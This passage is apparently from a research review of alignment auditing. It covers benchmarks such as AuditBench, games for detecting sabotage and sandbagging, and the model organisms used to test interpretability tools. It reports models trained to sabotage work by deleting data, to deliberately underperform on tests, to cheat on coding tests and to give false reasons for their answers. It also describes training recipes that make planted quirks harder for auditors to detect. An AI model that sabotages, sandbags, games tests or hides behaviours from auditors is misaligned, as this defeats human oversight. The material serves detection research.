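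Other tools distracted the agent. Models steered towards honesty often output false confessions, and the agent spent time following them up. Petri's summaries had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the audited model only about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to test ideas from them. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17, but its successes on animal welfare fell from 60 to 37.

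The agent also misread evidence it had seen. For the model that writes code to return the expected test answers, the SAE showed a feature for the format of competitive programming problems. The agent responded with general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the actual behaviour. Petri's summaries directly described the peppy model's growing enthusiasm, but the agent mistook it for sycophancy.

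These failures have different implications for the tools. If the agent never calls a tool, its low success rate is weak evidence about the tool, and a more capable agent might do much better. If the tool's output misleads the agent, that is a drawback of the tool, at least for this kind of user.

The tests without the agent may also account for part of the gap. A judge that knows the answer can see why a feature for programming problems matters, but an auditor who does not know it has no particular reason to connect the feature with cheating on tests. The test in which Claude Haiku 4.5 makes its own guesses avoids this problem, but the model cannot follow up on what it reads.

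An audit therefore measures the combination of a tool and its user. So did Im and colleagues' experiment, in which even artificial maps that revealed the answer didn't detectably improve people's choices. Because full audits take a lot of resources, testing a tool's output alone is still useful during development, but it can't replace comparing audits done with and without the tool.

### What ten guesses measure

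AuditBench's success rate is a form of recall. Each model has one planted behaviour, and the rate is the share of runs in which that behaviour appears anywhere on the agent's list. Wrong guesses do not affect the score, so an agent that submits nine wrong guesses and one right one still gets a full score. The instructions encourage long lists. They tell the agent that a planted behaviour certainly exists, and to explore widely and keep plausible candidates even when it is unsure.

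A simple calculation shows how much ten guesses can help. If each guess is independent and has probability p of being right, the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − p)¹⁰

A success rate of 35.5% then requires p ≈ 4.3%, and 58.0% requires p ≈ 8.3%. Real guesses are not independent, and an agent with good evidence may put the right answer first. But the reported rates alone are not enough to tell whether an agent was confident and correct or just had the answer somewhere in its list.

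The judge limits lucky hits by rejecting vague descriptions such as "the model is biased". But some of the planted behaviours are common faults that an agent might list for any chatbot, such as flattery or agreeing with users who are wrong. An agent that submitted the same list for every model, without investigating any of them, would score 36% if the list happened to describe five of the 14 behaviours. The actual agent probably relies much less on luck, since many of the behaviours are unusual. Lucky guesses also matter less when comparing tools, because the agent has ten guesses with each tool.

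All 56 audited models have a planted behaviour. The unmodified Llama serves only as a comparison, for example to check that the trained models show their behaviours more strongly. If the agent also audited the unmodified Llama under the same instructions, the researchers could count how often its guesses matched one of the 14 behaviours by chance, and how many faults it reported in a model with no planted behaviour.

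False alarms matter more when hidden behaviours are rare. If five of 100 models have a hidden behaviour, an auditing method that detects 60% of these but wrongly flags 20% of normal models would flag three of the five and 19 of the other 95. Only 3 of its 22 alarms, or 14%, would be correct. AuditBench estimates something like the detection rate but not the false-alarm rate.

The scoring also gives no credit for finding real faults that the researchers did not plant, as the commenter on Hubinger's proposal had feared. Some models in an early version of the benchmark had such a fault, because an error in the KTO training data had taught them to continue past the end of their own response and invent a reply from the user. The researchers found this behaviour in 20.3% of the audit transcripts they sampled, almost all from KTO-trained models. They corrected the data, retrained the models and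 repeated the experiments, and the success rates given here are from the corrected version.

### Games that include normal models

A few auditing games test for false alarms. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a researcher at Anthropic had two hours to classify five models. Three had learned to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and two were benign. The researcher used reports from Petri, based on about 2,100 test conversations, and classified all five correctly. They put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models.

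This audit was easier than AuditBench in one important respect, because the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage. Petri's summaries and average scores still revealed only one of the three. Petri had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but they were lost when it combined results from many conversations. The human auditor found them by reading the most suspicious transcripts. Evidence can therefore be lost within a tool, even when no separate agent is involved. The audit relied on the models' behaviour, so it does not show how often interpretability tools raise false alarms.

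The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, included normal models in a game about *sandbagging*, where a model hides its abilities by deliberately doing badly on tests. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared two underperforming models and three normal ones, some with odd habits meant to mislead the auditors. To win, the auditors had to identify both underperforming models without accusing a normal one. They classified only one of the five correctly, and two in a later phase when they could also train the models. Black-box methods, such as reading test transcripts and trying different prompts, were largely ineffective. White-box *probes*, simple classifiers trained on activations, were more promising, but the misleading habits also triggered them. Further training on correct answers restored the hidden abilities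 in every case, but it sometimes improved normal models too, so it was more reliable for removing underperformance than for detecting it. The Institute's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* adds that the promising methods need deeper access to a model than outside evaluators often get.

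## Whether planted behaviours are a fair test

An auditing game is a good test of a tool only if a planted behaviour is about as hard to find as one learned in ordinary training. Researchers usually plant behaviours by *fine-tuning*, or training a finished model a little further, often on data about a single subject. AI companies train their models on far more varied data. If narrow training leaves traces that varied training does not, a tool can pass the test by detecting those traces and then fail on a real model.

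*Narrow finetuning is different* (Cloud and Slocum, 2025) describes an early case in which Slocum implanted false facts in models for practice audits. The models brought up these facts in conversations that had little to do with them, which made the audits too easy. When two colleagues applied the logit lens, they found signs of the facts in the activations before anyone had asked about them.

Cloud and Slocum also gave reasons not to dismiss such experiments. Narrow training happens in practice, since some companies let customers fine-tune commercial models on narrow data. And a model with a secret plan might represent it in its activations most of the time, much as these models did with their false facts.

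### Reading the training topic from unrelated text

The two colleagues turned their observation into a systematic test. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms built from seven language models with 1 to 32 billion parameters:

- Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, such as wrong advice on baking cakes.
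- Six had trained on harmful advice about medicine, extreme sports or money. This can cause *emergent misalignment*, in which a model also starts to misbehave on other subjects.
- Six played a guessing game in which they gave hints about a secret word.
- One had acquired a love of cats by training on nothing but lists of numbers.

The researchers ran each organism and its original model on the first few tokens of 10,000 random texts. At each of the first five positions, they subtracted the original model's middle-layer activation from the organism's and averaged the differences over all the texts. Because the texts were unrelated to the planted behaviour, the average difference, δ, contains what the organism adds regardless of the input.

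They read δ in two main ways. The first used a *Patchscope*, a prompt that sets up a pattern of repeating tokens. The researchers replaced the activation at the prompt's last token with a scaled copy of δ and recorded the model's most likely next tokens. For the cat model, these included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". At the most revealing position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 tokens were relevant to the training topic, depending on the kind of organism and the model. The second way used δ as a steering vector while the organism answered everyday requests. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the cat model wrote about coffee for cat lovers.

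They tested whether this output was useful to someone who did not know the answer by giving it to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send a few prompts to both models. A comparison agent saw only ordinary responses but could send more prompts. Another language model graded the agents' conclusions from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 meant roughly that the agent had found the general topic, and higher grades required details such as the false oven temperature.

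| Agent | Prompts allowed | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Without activation differences | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent could usually name the topic without asking the organism any questions. It found the details much less often, so the traces mostly show what the training data was about. The comparison agent had no help choosing its prompts. Such help, which the best black-box tools in AuditBench provide, might have narrowed the gap.

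Real auditors may not have a copy of the model from just before it acquired a behaviour. For five false facts in two models, the researchers therefore compared the model with a version from before chat training. The agent did about as well, even though the difference between the versions now also included all the effects of chat training. Chat training alone left little or no readable trace. A tool that depends on such traces could therefore do well on these models with planted behaviours but find nothing in a model that learned the same behaviour from varied data.

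Minder and colleagues suspected *overfitting*, in which a model adapts too closely to its training data. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict the documents better by representing cakes all the time. To test this, they replaced the part of the organism's activation that lies along δ with the same part of the original model's activation:

h̃ = P h(original) + (I − P) h(organism), where P = δδᵀ / ‖δ‖²

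If an activation consisted of two numbers and δ pointed along the first, the replacement would take the first number from the original model and the second from the organism. In all three models tested, the replacement made predictions worse on the training documents, and in two it made them better on ordinary text, as overfitting would imply. The exception was a Gemma model, in which replacing activations along other directions was also disruptive. The researchers told a reader of an earlier blog version of the paper that organisms with all their weights trained had the same traces, so the effect doesn't depend on the common shortcut of training only a small set of added weights.

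Minder and colleagues removed much of the signal by adding unrelated text to the training data. They kept 40,000 documents about a false fact and added up to 80,000 ordinary web texts. As few as 4,000 web texts weakened the signal substantially, and with 40,000, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the models, especially Llama 3.2 1B, also learned the false facts less well, so part of the reduction may have come from planting a weaker behaviour. The researchers recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while checking that the model still learns what it is supposed to.

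### The same behaviour planted in seven ways

To separate the effect of a training method from the strength of the behaviour, researchers have to hold the strength constant. AuditBench found large differences between planting methods but did not match its models for strength. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) matched models for strength. In two small models, OLMo 2 1B and Gemma 3 1B, the researchers planted three harmless quirks: eight false facts about baking, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts.

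The researchers used three kinds of training data: example conversations and synthetic documents, both used in AuditBench, and pairs of responses for *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other. They trained the finished model on each kind, with and without an equal amount of unrelated data, which gives six recipes.

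The seventh recipe builds the quirk into the model's original training. OLMo's developers published all of its training data, so the researchers could rerun its DPO stage with some of the data changed or added to favour the quirk. This *integrated* recipe approximates how a quirk might arise if a developer's own data happened to encourage it.

The researchers adjusted the learning rate and the amount of data until all versions of a quirk were about equally strong. In OLMo, the false baking facts appeared in 23% to 31% of responses to relevant prompts, the food preference in 9% to 15%, and submarines in 75% to 81%. The quirks almost never appeared on unrelated prompts. They excluded the submarine models trained on documents from the main comparison because an investigator could partly guess the quirk from the models' ordinary responses.

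They then tested activation oracles, steering with activation differences, the logit lens and the *Jacobian lens*, a variant of the logit lens that corrects for how representations change between layers. For oracles and steering, a language model that had not been told the quirk had to name it. For the two lenses, a judge that was told the quirk measured how much probability the lenses assigned to related tokens, which shows only that the information was present.

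For most quirks and methods, scores differed greatly between the easiest and hardest versions. No ranking of the recipes held across all quirks, methods and base models. The integrated recipe was the most consistent, with the lowest or second-lowest scores for oracles and steering in almost every case. But the logit lens worked comparatively well on the integrated version of the food preference. An organism that is hard for one tool may therefore be easy for another, and a benchmark's choice of recipe can affect which tool looks better.

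The researchers made 96 more organisms by *distillation*. For each one, they trained a fresh model on conversations written by an existing organism, its *teacher*, which was always of the other model type. The table shows how often an investigator using an activation oracle identified the quirk.

| Organisms | Average success |
|---|---|
| All seven recipes | 41.1% |
| Integrated recipe only | 10.8% |
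| Distilled from teachers trained on conversations | 28.9% |
| Distilled from teachers trained on documents | 21.7% |
| Distilled from teachers given DPO after their original training | 6.0% |
| Distilled from teachers with the integrated recipe | 4.8% |

Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the data used to plant quirks in finished models has an unnatural style, which may make the quirks easier for tools to detect. A distilled model avoids this because it learns from its teacher's normal writing. They recommend distilling from DPO-trained teachers to make hard test cases with limited resources, since few developers publish the data that the integrated recipe requires.

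Chance seems to explain little of the variation. The researchers trained the baking quirk into OLMo with the data in three different orders, and scores barely changed. However, most tools were bad at finding this quirk, so scores had little room to vary. The source of the data did matter. When the researchers planted the submarine habit with newly generated data, it was just as strong but generally harder to find.

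Mixing in unrelated data did not reliably make quirks harder to find. In eight comparisons with activation oracles on OLMo, it substantially lowered success in two, raised it in two, and made little difference in four. This conflicts with Minder and colleagues' results, possibly because the behaviours they planted weakened as the share of unrelated data grew, whereas Szablewski and colleagues retuned the training to keep the quirk equally strong. The two studies also used different tools and training data, so strength may not be the whole explanation.

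In all these tests, the tools could compare the model with the original. They generally did worse without it, and auditors of commercial models often have no natural reference model. The experiment also used very small models and harmless quirks. The integrated recipe changed only one stage of training, and the researchers expect quirks introduced at earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

### Organisms damaged by their training

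Training can damage an organism and make it harder to audit, so the harder organisms in the results so far are not necessarily more realistic. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026) warned that many released organisms follow instructions less well than the models they were made from. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) gives an example from the baking family. Two organisms expressed the false facts equally often, but one repeated itself in ordinary conversation, and the logit lens found fewer relevant tokens in that one.

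Wang and colleagues propose checking every organism against its original model on three criteria:

- *Behaviour*: the planted behaviour should appear when its trigger is present and not otherwise.
- *Capability*: the organism should keep its general knowledge, its ability to hold a conversation and, where relevant, its expertise in a particular field.
- *Naturalness*: a judge should be unable to distinguish the organism's reasoning on maths problems from the original's, and Minder and colleagues' Patchscope method should not reveal the training topic.

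The researchers applied these checks to 80 models from an earlier collection called Pando, which had been trained to answer yes-or-no questions, such as whether to buy a car, by following a hidden rule. Supervised fine-tuning had reduced their conversation scores to 86% of the original model's and their natural reasoning scores to 47%. One model could no longer explain its decisions. The researchers retrained all 80 with direct preference optimization (DPO), which reversed much of the damage, and then tested nine interpretability tools on both versions. The logit lens improved most on the models that had regained the most knowledge and conversational ability.

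The pattern was similar for 19 organisms from the *Lottery* collection, where logit lens results had a rank correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. These correlations may partly reflect other differences between the organisms, but they suggest that bad training can also make a test too hard, the opposite of the problem Minder and colleagues found.

Wang and colleagues also trained new model organisms from Llama 3.1 8B, each with one of three biases in answering medical questions. The biases were towards diagnosing women with rheumatoid arthritis, recommending aggressive treatment for young patients, and recommending low doses for Asian patients. The researchers draw three recommendations from these models.

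They advise using DPO instead of supervised fine-tuning. Among organisms that had learned the bias well enough, those trained with DPO kept a larger share of the original model's medical accuracy, by 10 to 17 percentage points.

They also advise against routinely mixing in chat data. Doing so made the organisms' reasoning easier to tell from the original model's in all six comparisons, because the organisms copied the style of the added data. In one set, 11.1% of answers contained bulleted lists, up from 1.5%. The medical organisms had almost no readable traces to begin with, so mixing had little to remove, and the result does not really contradict Minder and colleagues' advice. Developers can check for traces before deciding whether to mix in chat data.

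Finally, they recommend *merging*, which moves the organism's weights part of the way back to the original's:

W = (1 − q) W(original) + q W(trained)

With q = 0.8, a weight that training raised from 0.50 to 0.60 becomes 0.58. In one organism with the age bias, the bias was as strong at q = 0.8 as before merging, but it was below the required level at 0.6 and lower. Medical accuracy and natural reasoning recovered as q fell, so a moderate value preserved the behaviour while undoing some of the damage.

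An auditing agent then investigated 163 organisms. It found the race bias most easily and the age bias least easily. All three white-box tools helped it find the race bias, but steering towards honesty made it slightly worse at finding the age bias. The agent did best without white-box tools when the organism mentioned its bias in its written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues conclude that their checks predict how well an audit will go, but the direction of the relationship varied. Organisms with the race bias revealed more through the Jacobian lens if they had kept more medical accuracy, while those with the gender bias revealed less if they had kept more conversational ability. A benchmark's designers can use the checks to identify a damaged organism, but not yet to determine whether the damage makes a tool look better or worse.

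Another drawback of the check for readable traces is that it uses an interpretability method to decide which organisms are acceptable. If developers keep only organisms that this method cannot read, the benchmark will be biased against similar methods. The same would happen if they chose recipes because activation oracles fail on them. Developers have to justify a recipe by its resemblance to real training, not by how hard the resulting organisms are to interpret.

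### Whether audit scores should guide research

Marks (2025), in *Towards Alignment Auditing as a Numbers-Go-Up Science*, proposed measuring the field's progress by success in such audits. Auditing researchers would build tools that help an auditing agent succeed more often on a standard set of tests. Marks, who had worked on Anthropic's hidden-objective game, compared auditing with fields such as performance optimisation (making AI systems run efficiently), where researchers agree on which numbers should improve.

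The best argument for testing tools on planted behaviours is that researchers otherwise have little to go on except each other's opinions. The inventors of a tool usually design their own test for it, so nobody can tell whether it works better than its competitors. For example, several groups have published ways of disturbing a model's activations until it reveals something, each with a different evaluation. If an agent tried all these tools on the same models, researchers could compare the tools directly. They could also repeat the test during a project instead of waiting to see how others receive the finished paper.

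Marks attached conditions. Marks wanted many more high-quality models for open-ended audits, including some with faults that nobody had planted, and warned that some tools might work only on model organisms. Only one such model was available at the time, and making it had taken the equivalent of 8 to 12 months of one person's full-time work. AuditBench, which Marks co-wrote, later provided 56 models, but all their target behaviours were planted.

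In a comment on the same page, the AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that "bad metrics are worse than no metrics" because they mislead people. Ngo argued that major scientific advances change which questions researchers ask, so nobody can choose the right measure in advance. A biologist before Darwin, for example, could not have listed the problems that evolution would solve. Ngo wanted new researchers to try to understand misalignment better than anyone else, and feared that a standard score would teach them to optimise a proxy designed by someone else.

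Marks agreed that bad metrics are worse than none, but replied that Ngo had not shown this one to be bad. Marks also argued that solving a problem nobody else can solve is a good way to prove an insight is real. So they disagree partly about whether audit scores in particular are misleading, and the later experiments are relevant to that question.

These results make Ngo's warning concrete. On the organisms Minder and colleagues studied, a tool that detects the traces of narrow training could easily outscore one that detects something planted and natural behaviours have in common. Researchers guided by that score would abandon the second tool. Szablewski and colleagues' results also suggest that even a real improvement on one recipe may not carry over to another.

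But these experiments also support Marks, because the researchers found the flaws by scoring tools on organisms and varying the conditions. A researcher who relied on personal judgement could have been misled by the same traces without finding out. The evidence is a stronger reason to distrust scores from one kind of organism than to distrust scoring in general. It does not answer Ngo's broader point that, with a better theory, researchers might see the whole task as the wrong one.

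Two other commenters focused on the organisms. Ryan Greenblatt, who was broadly supportive, worried that the organisms would differ too much from the cases that matter most. Behavioural tests work well on current models, which are bad at keeping secrets, but Greenblatt did not expect them to work on the most worrying future systems. Fabien Roger thought building good organisms was the hard and valuable part. In Roger's view, a method usually either solves a given organism or fails completely, so raising an agent's success rate from 50% to 60% means little. Marks took such gradual gains more seriously.

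### Tasks where simpler methods fail

The mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind wants to judge interpretability by its practical value. It has moved towards tasks that stand in for an eventual goal and give clear feedback, and it looks for ways a model's internals can help where standard techniques fail. For example, if a model adds a security flaw to important code, developers need to know whether it did so deliberately or by mistake, but its behaviour may look the same in both cases.

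The team thinks interpretability is good at producing unexpected insights but bad at giving complete or precise explanations. It therefore prefers to gather evidence about a specific incident, where an incomplete explanation can still be useful, rather than try to prove that a model is safe.

Martian, an interpretability company that announced a $1 million prize for research in the field, warns against comparing interpretability methods only with each other, which it calls "grading on a curve". If all the methods are weak, the best one can look impressive and still be worse than a well-chosen prompt. Martian wants benchmarks to include the strongest simple methods and to test explanations across different domains and programming languages. It also wants researchers to check that a change made with an interpretability tool does not break something that worked before.

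On AuditBench, the best black-box tools beat the white-box ones, which supports the demand for strong baselines. The medical audits show that the practical standard is hard to meet. White-box tools would be most valuable for biases that an auditor cannot find by other means, but in these audits the tools helped most clearly with race, the easiest bias to find.

The comment *I support the "focus on downstream tasks" pivot* favours artificial problems over current ones because a task can be practical today and still be a poor guide to future systems. For example, writing the first words of a model's response may get it to reveal hidden information now, but a more capable model might anticipate this. On this view, researchers should build model organisms, which are models with planted behaviours, to resemble future systems, even if no current model behaves that way.

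How realistic an organism has to be also depends on its purpose. *Three types of model organism* distinguishes organisms that imitate a real case from *worst-case* organisms, which set an upper limit on a problem's difficulty. A worst-case organism need not be realistic, because if it is harder than any natural case, a tool that succeeds on it should also succeed on the natural cases. The distilled organisms in the *Lottery* collection might serve this purpose, but nobody has shown that they are harder than natural behaviours.

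### Claims that can fail

A tool can score well in an audit by giving useful hints, even if its account of the model is wrong. The agent that saw "cat" and "kitty" could name the training topic without learning how the model produces its answers. Lee and colleagues set a stricter standard, arguing that interpretability claims must be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. Someone who says that a feature causes a behaviour should state in advance what changing the feature will do and which result would prove the claim wrong.

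Some researchers consider many current interpretability claims weak because changing a feature often affects several behaviours at once, has different effects on similar inputs, or gives the same result as changing an unrelated feature. In one case, researchers used chat data to find a feature for refusing requests, but the feature did not carry over to ordinary web text. An explanation that held up under such changes in data could help developers predict which inputs will cause problems before users encounter them.

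This standard allows the use of audit scores, but it also applies to researchers' explanations of them. Minder and colleagues' overfitting explanation was specific enough to test. It correctly predicted that removing the average difference would make predictions worse on the training documents, and its prediction about ordinary text held in two of three models. Their proposed remedy, mixing in unrelated data, worked in their own experiments but often failed in those of Szablewski and colleagues, so overfitting to a single topic is probably not the only thing that makes a planted behaviour easy to find.

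## Machine predictors: forecasting a model's answers on new inputs

Audit scores depend heavily on how researchers planted the behaviour. Prediction tests can avoid this problem, because researchers can measure a model's answers to new inputs without planting a behaviour in it. But tests with human participants are slow, expensive and often too small to give precise results. Researchers have therefore replaced the participants with other models, at first small ones trained for the task and later general-purpose language models.

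*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) sets out a common procedure. A predictor P receives an input x, the model's answer y and an edited input x′. It forecasts the answer to x′ once without an explanation e and once with it:

ŷ₁ = P(x, y, x′)

ŷ₂ = P(x, y, e, x′)

An explanation is useful to the extent that a program forecasts the model's answers more accurately with it than without it. The program can make the second forecast with no memory of the first, so practice can't raise the second score.

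### Trained agents as stand-ins for participants

*Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) uses simulations to help choose which explanations to test on people. Most human studies compare only a few popular methods at their default settings, because each extra condition needs more participants. In a *simulated evaluation* (SimEval), a machine learning model called the agent receives what a participant would see, such as a person's details and the LIME weights for the output of the model being explained. The agent trains on examples with the correct answers, much as participants do in a learning phase. Its accuracy on new examples indicates how much relevant information the explanation contains.

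The researchers compared agents with people on three tasks. For forward simulation, they used Hase and Bansal's published results. Agents and people judged whether a model's output would rise if one input variable rose in the second, counterfactual task, and whether a model's training data contained the false ages from Kaur and colleagues' study in the third. For the last two tasks, the researchers recruited 20 people online for each type of explanation.

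| Task | Explanation | Agent | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward simulation | LIME | 94.2% | 81.9% |
| | Anchor | 89.2% | 75.8% |
| | None | 82.3% | 70.7% |
| Effect of raising a variable | LIME | 94.5% | 69.4% |
| | SHAP | 52.5% | 41.4% |
| | Generalised additive model | 53.5% | 45.7% |
| | None | 55.6% | 48.6% |
| Error in the training data | SHAP | 100% | 67.4% |
| | Generalised additive model | 100% | 64.4% |
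| | LIME | 75.9% | 48.0% |
| | None | 67.3% | 40.7% |

The agents in the first two tasks had 16 training examples. In the third, each example contained 1,000 data points with their explanations.

Where one explanation was much better than another for the agent, it was also better for people. Only LIME helped with the counterfactual task, and only SHAP and the additive model revealed the data error. Smaller differences were unreliable. In the counterfactual task, the order of the three unhelpful conditions reversed when the agent had 1,000 training examples instead of 16. The forward simulation comparison is also inexact, because the human scores match Hase and Bansal's averages for tabular data, which include counterfactual questions.

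The agents were far more accurate than people, and Chen and colleagues advise against using an agent's score to predict human performance. An agent's success shows that the explanations contain the necessary information, but people may not be able to extract it. SimEvals are still useful for planning a study. With only ten data points per example, the agent's accuracy on the data error fell to 84% with SHAP, so the researchers showed participants scatter plots of 1,000 points.

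### GPT-4 as the predictor

An explanation that helps a program predict a model's answers may mean nothing to a person. In *ALMANACS*, Mills, Su and colleagues (2023) give the extreme example of an "explanation" that is just a copy of the model's weights, which would allow perfect prediction but almost no understanding. They chose GPT-4 as the predictor because they wanted one that could use only explanations people can read. They also wanted developers to be able to tune an explanation method by testing many versions, which is impractical with human participants.

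Their benchmark contains yes/no questions on 12 topics, such as hiring decisions, moral dilemmas and power seeking. The questions have no objectively correct answers, so GPT-4 could not predict the model's answers just by working out the correct ones. Each topic has 15 templates with five gaps, and each gap can take any of 15 phrases. Some phrases appear only in the test questions, so GPT-4 has to generalise beyond the examples it has seen. For each test question, GPT-4 saw the ten most similar training questions, the model's answers to them and explanations of those answers. It never saw an explanation for the test question, which might have revealed the answer.

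GPT-4 forecast the probability that the model would answer "Yes". If the true probability is y and the forecast is ŷ, the error is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = y ln(y/ŷ) + (1 − y) ln((1 − y)/(1 − ŷ))

A perfect forecast scores 0. If the model answers "Yes" with probability 0.8 and the forecast is 0.6, the error is 0.8 ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.4) ≈ 0.09.

GPT-4's average errors without explanations were close to this, at 0.10 for one small language model and 0.08 for another. Mills and colleagues then tried four kinds of explanation: a similar question with a different answer, the model's own step-by-step reasoning, the words that received the most attention in the last layer, and integrated gradients. With these, average errors were 0.09 to 0.10 for the first model and 0.08 to 0.10 for the second, so no method reliably helped. A logistic regression, a simple statistical model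 that used no explanations, had errors of only 0.11 and 0.09.

Such a result could mean that GPT-4 is bad at using explanations. To check, the researchers built an artificial model that computes its answer from a weighted sum of five numbers, one for each gap in the template. GPT-4's error fell from 0.54 without an explanation to 0.30 with a vague description of how the gaps affected the answer, and to 0.16 with the exact weights. GPT-4 could therefore use good explanations, at least of a very simple model.

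The researchers also hired ten people for 40 hours each to make predictions on five of the topics. Overall, no explanation method clearly helped them either. But explanations did help people with hiring decisions, where GPT-4 did equally well without any. GPT-4 predicted better than people in almost every comparison, so explanations had less room to improve its predictions. Mills and colleagues infer that the benchmark is more likely to miss a real benefit than to report a false one. Language models used as predictors can also bypass explanations, according to the subtitle of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Comparing predictions made with and without explanations shows whether they help the model making the predictions, but not whether they would help a person.

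### Models trained to explain themselves truthfully or falsely

Some models will reveal the rule behind their answers if asked in the right way, which makes it hard to tell whether an interpretability tool helped an auditor find it. For example, an auditor with a sparse autoencoder might see a feature for car prices, ask the model about prices and get a full description of its rule. The auditor's score would rise, but a better question might have produced the same description without the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, call this the *elicitation confounder*. They argue that earlier audits, including AuditBench, did not control for it, because the auditing agent could question the model without a fixed limit and the researchers did not control what the model would reveal about itself.

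Pando is a collection of 720 versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Wang and colleagues tested their quality checks on 80 of them. Each model in Pando reads a description with ten *fields*, five numeric and five with two possible values, and answers yes or no. The questions are whether to buy a car, whether to watch a film, or whether a request to an AI system violates policy.

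A randomly generated decision tree determines the correct answers. The simplest trees test one field, such as "yes if the car is used". A tree of depth d uses d of the ten fields and has 2ᵈ − 1 branching points, so a tree of depth 4 has 15. The researchers trained each model on 100,000 examples and kept it only if it matched its tree's answers more than 95% of the time.

They divided the models into three groups of 240 according to what the models learned to say about their answers:

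- *Truthful* models give a short reason based on the real rule.
- *False* models give a reason based on another rule that uses entirely different fields. A model that decides by whether logging is off might cite the user's access to tools.
- *Silent* models learned only to answer yes or no. When asked for a reason, they usually give none or make one up.

Every prediction method received the same ten random inputs and the model's answers to them. A method with a tool also received the tool's output for those ten inputs. GPT-5.1 then proposed a rule for the model's answers, and GPT-4.1 applied this rule to 90 new inputs. The black-box alternative to the tools was prefilling the model's reply with "yes, because" or "no, because".

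The table shows how many of the new answers each method predicted correctly, averaged over the three scenarios and four tree depths. The 90% confidence intervals are about ±2 points.

| Information added to the ten examples | Silent models | Truthful models | False models |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| Prefilled reasons | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
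| Gradient | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

When the model explained itself truthfully, asking it for its reasons worked best. When it gave no reason or a false one, the two gradient-based methods improved accuracy by about 3 to 5 points. The logit lens, SAE features and circuit tracing gave no reliable benefit in any group. Prefilling slightly lowered accuracy on the models that gave false reasons, because GPT-5.1 sometimes relied on those reasons.

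RelP helped much more with identifying the fields in the rule than with predicting answers. Zhong and colleagues scored field identification with F1, which combines precision and recall. On silent models, RelP raised the average F1 from 61.6% to 78.4%. With trees of depth 4, it raised F1 from 34.0% to 56.7%, but accuracy only from 57.2% to 60.8%. Someone can know that a rule depends on a car's price and year without knowing the cut-off values or how the two combine, and ten examples contain little information about these details. RelP's advantage in accuracy was largest with only three examples, when it was about 10 points ahead of the examples alone on the silent and false models.

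GPT-5.1 could have made better use of the examples. Zhong and colleagues also tested an ordinary program that generates 200,000 random decision trees, discards those that contradict the ten answers, and predicts by a vote among the rest. It scored 77.1% on silent models and 78.5% on false ones without using the model's internals. RelP beat this program by 2.6 points on the silent models and 0.2 on the false ones. The program had an advantage because it assumes that the rule is a decision tree, and an auditor would not usually know the form of a rule. Still, the comparison suggests that part of RelP's benefit came from making up for GPT-5.1's weak use of the examples.

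### How much a tool can add

Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can contribute. Let D be the examples that a predictor has seen, V the model's own explanation, W the tool's output, and X a new input to which the model answers Y. Acc* is the accuracy of the best possible predictor with the information in brackets, which also sees X. Then

0 ≤ Acc*(D, V, W) − Acc*(D, V) ≤ √(½ I(Y; W | D, V, X))

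The *conditional mutual information* I(Y; W | D, V, X) measures how much the tool's output W reduces uncertainty about the answer Y for someone who already has D, V and X. It is measured here in *nats*. A fair coin toss has ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats of uncertainty.

If the tool's output contributes 0.02 nats, accuracy rises by at most √(½ × 0.02) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points. A gain of this size is possible if "yes" and "no" are equally likely given the examples and the tool's output points to the right answer 60% of the time. The output then contributes about 0.02 nats, and a predictor that follows it improves from 50% to 60% accuracy.

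The proof starts from the fact that the best predictor always picks the more probable answer. A tool can raise the predictor's accuracy only by changing these probabilities, and the gain cannot exceed the average size of the change. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, then limits how much a given amount of information can change a probability.

The real gain can be much smaller than the limit. Suppose the examples already make "yes" 90% likely, and the tool's output lowers this to 80% half the time and raises it to 100% the other half. The output provides about 0.075 nats of information about the answer, so the formula allows a gain of up to 19 points. But the best guess is "yes" either way, so the tool doesn't improve accuracy.

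This result makes the elicitation confounder precise. If the examples and the model's explanation already determine the answer, the mutual information is zero and even a perfect tool cannot help the best predictor. A test of interpretability tools therefore has to include cases where the examples and the explanation are not enough to predict the answer.

The limit does not apply to ordinary predictors such as GPT-5.1. A tool's output can improve their predictions without adding new information if it points to something they missed in the examples. A gain in accuracy therefore does not prove that the tool found information unavailable from outside the model.

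### Why gradients did better

The gradient method measures how strongly the model's preference for "yes" over "no" responds to small changes in each token's representation, then sums the results over each field's tokens. RelP is similar but changes the rules of the backward calculation. Zhong and colleagues think these methods worked because they track what the model does with a field. The other tools mostly reflect which fields appear in the description, and all ten always appear.

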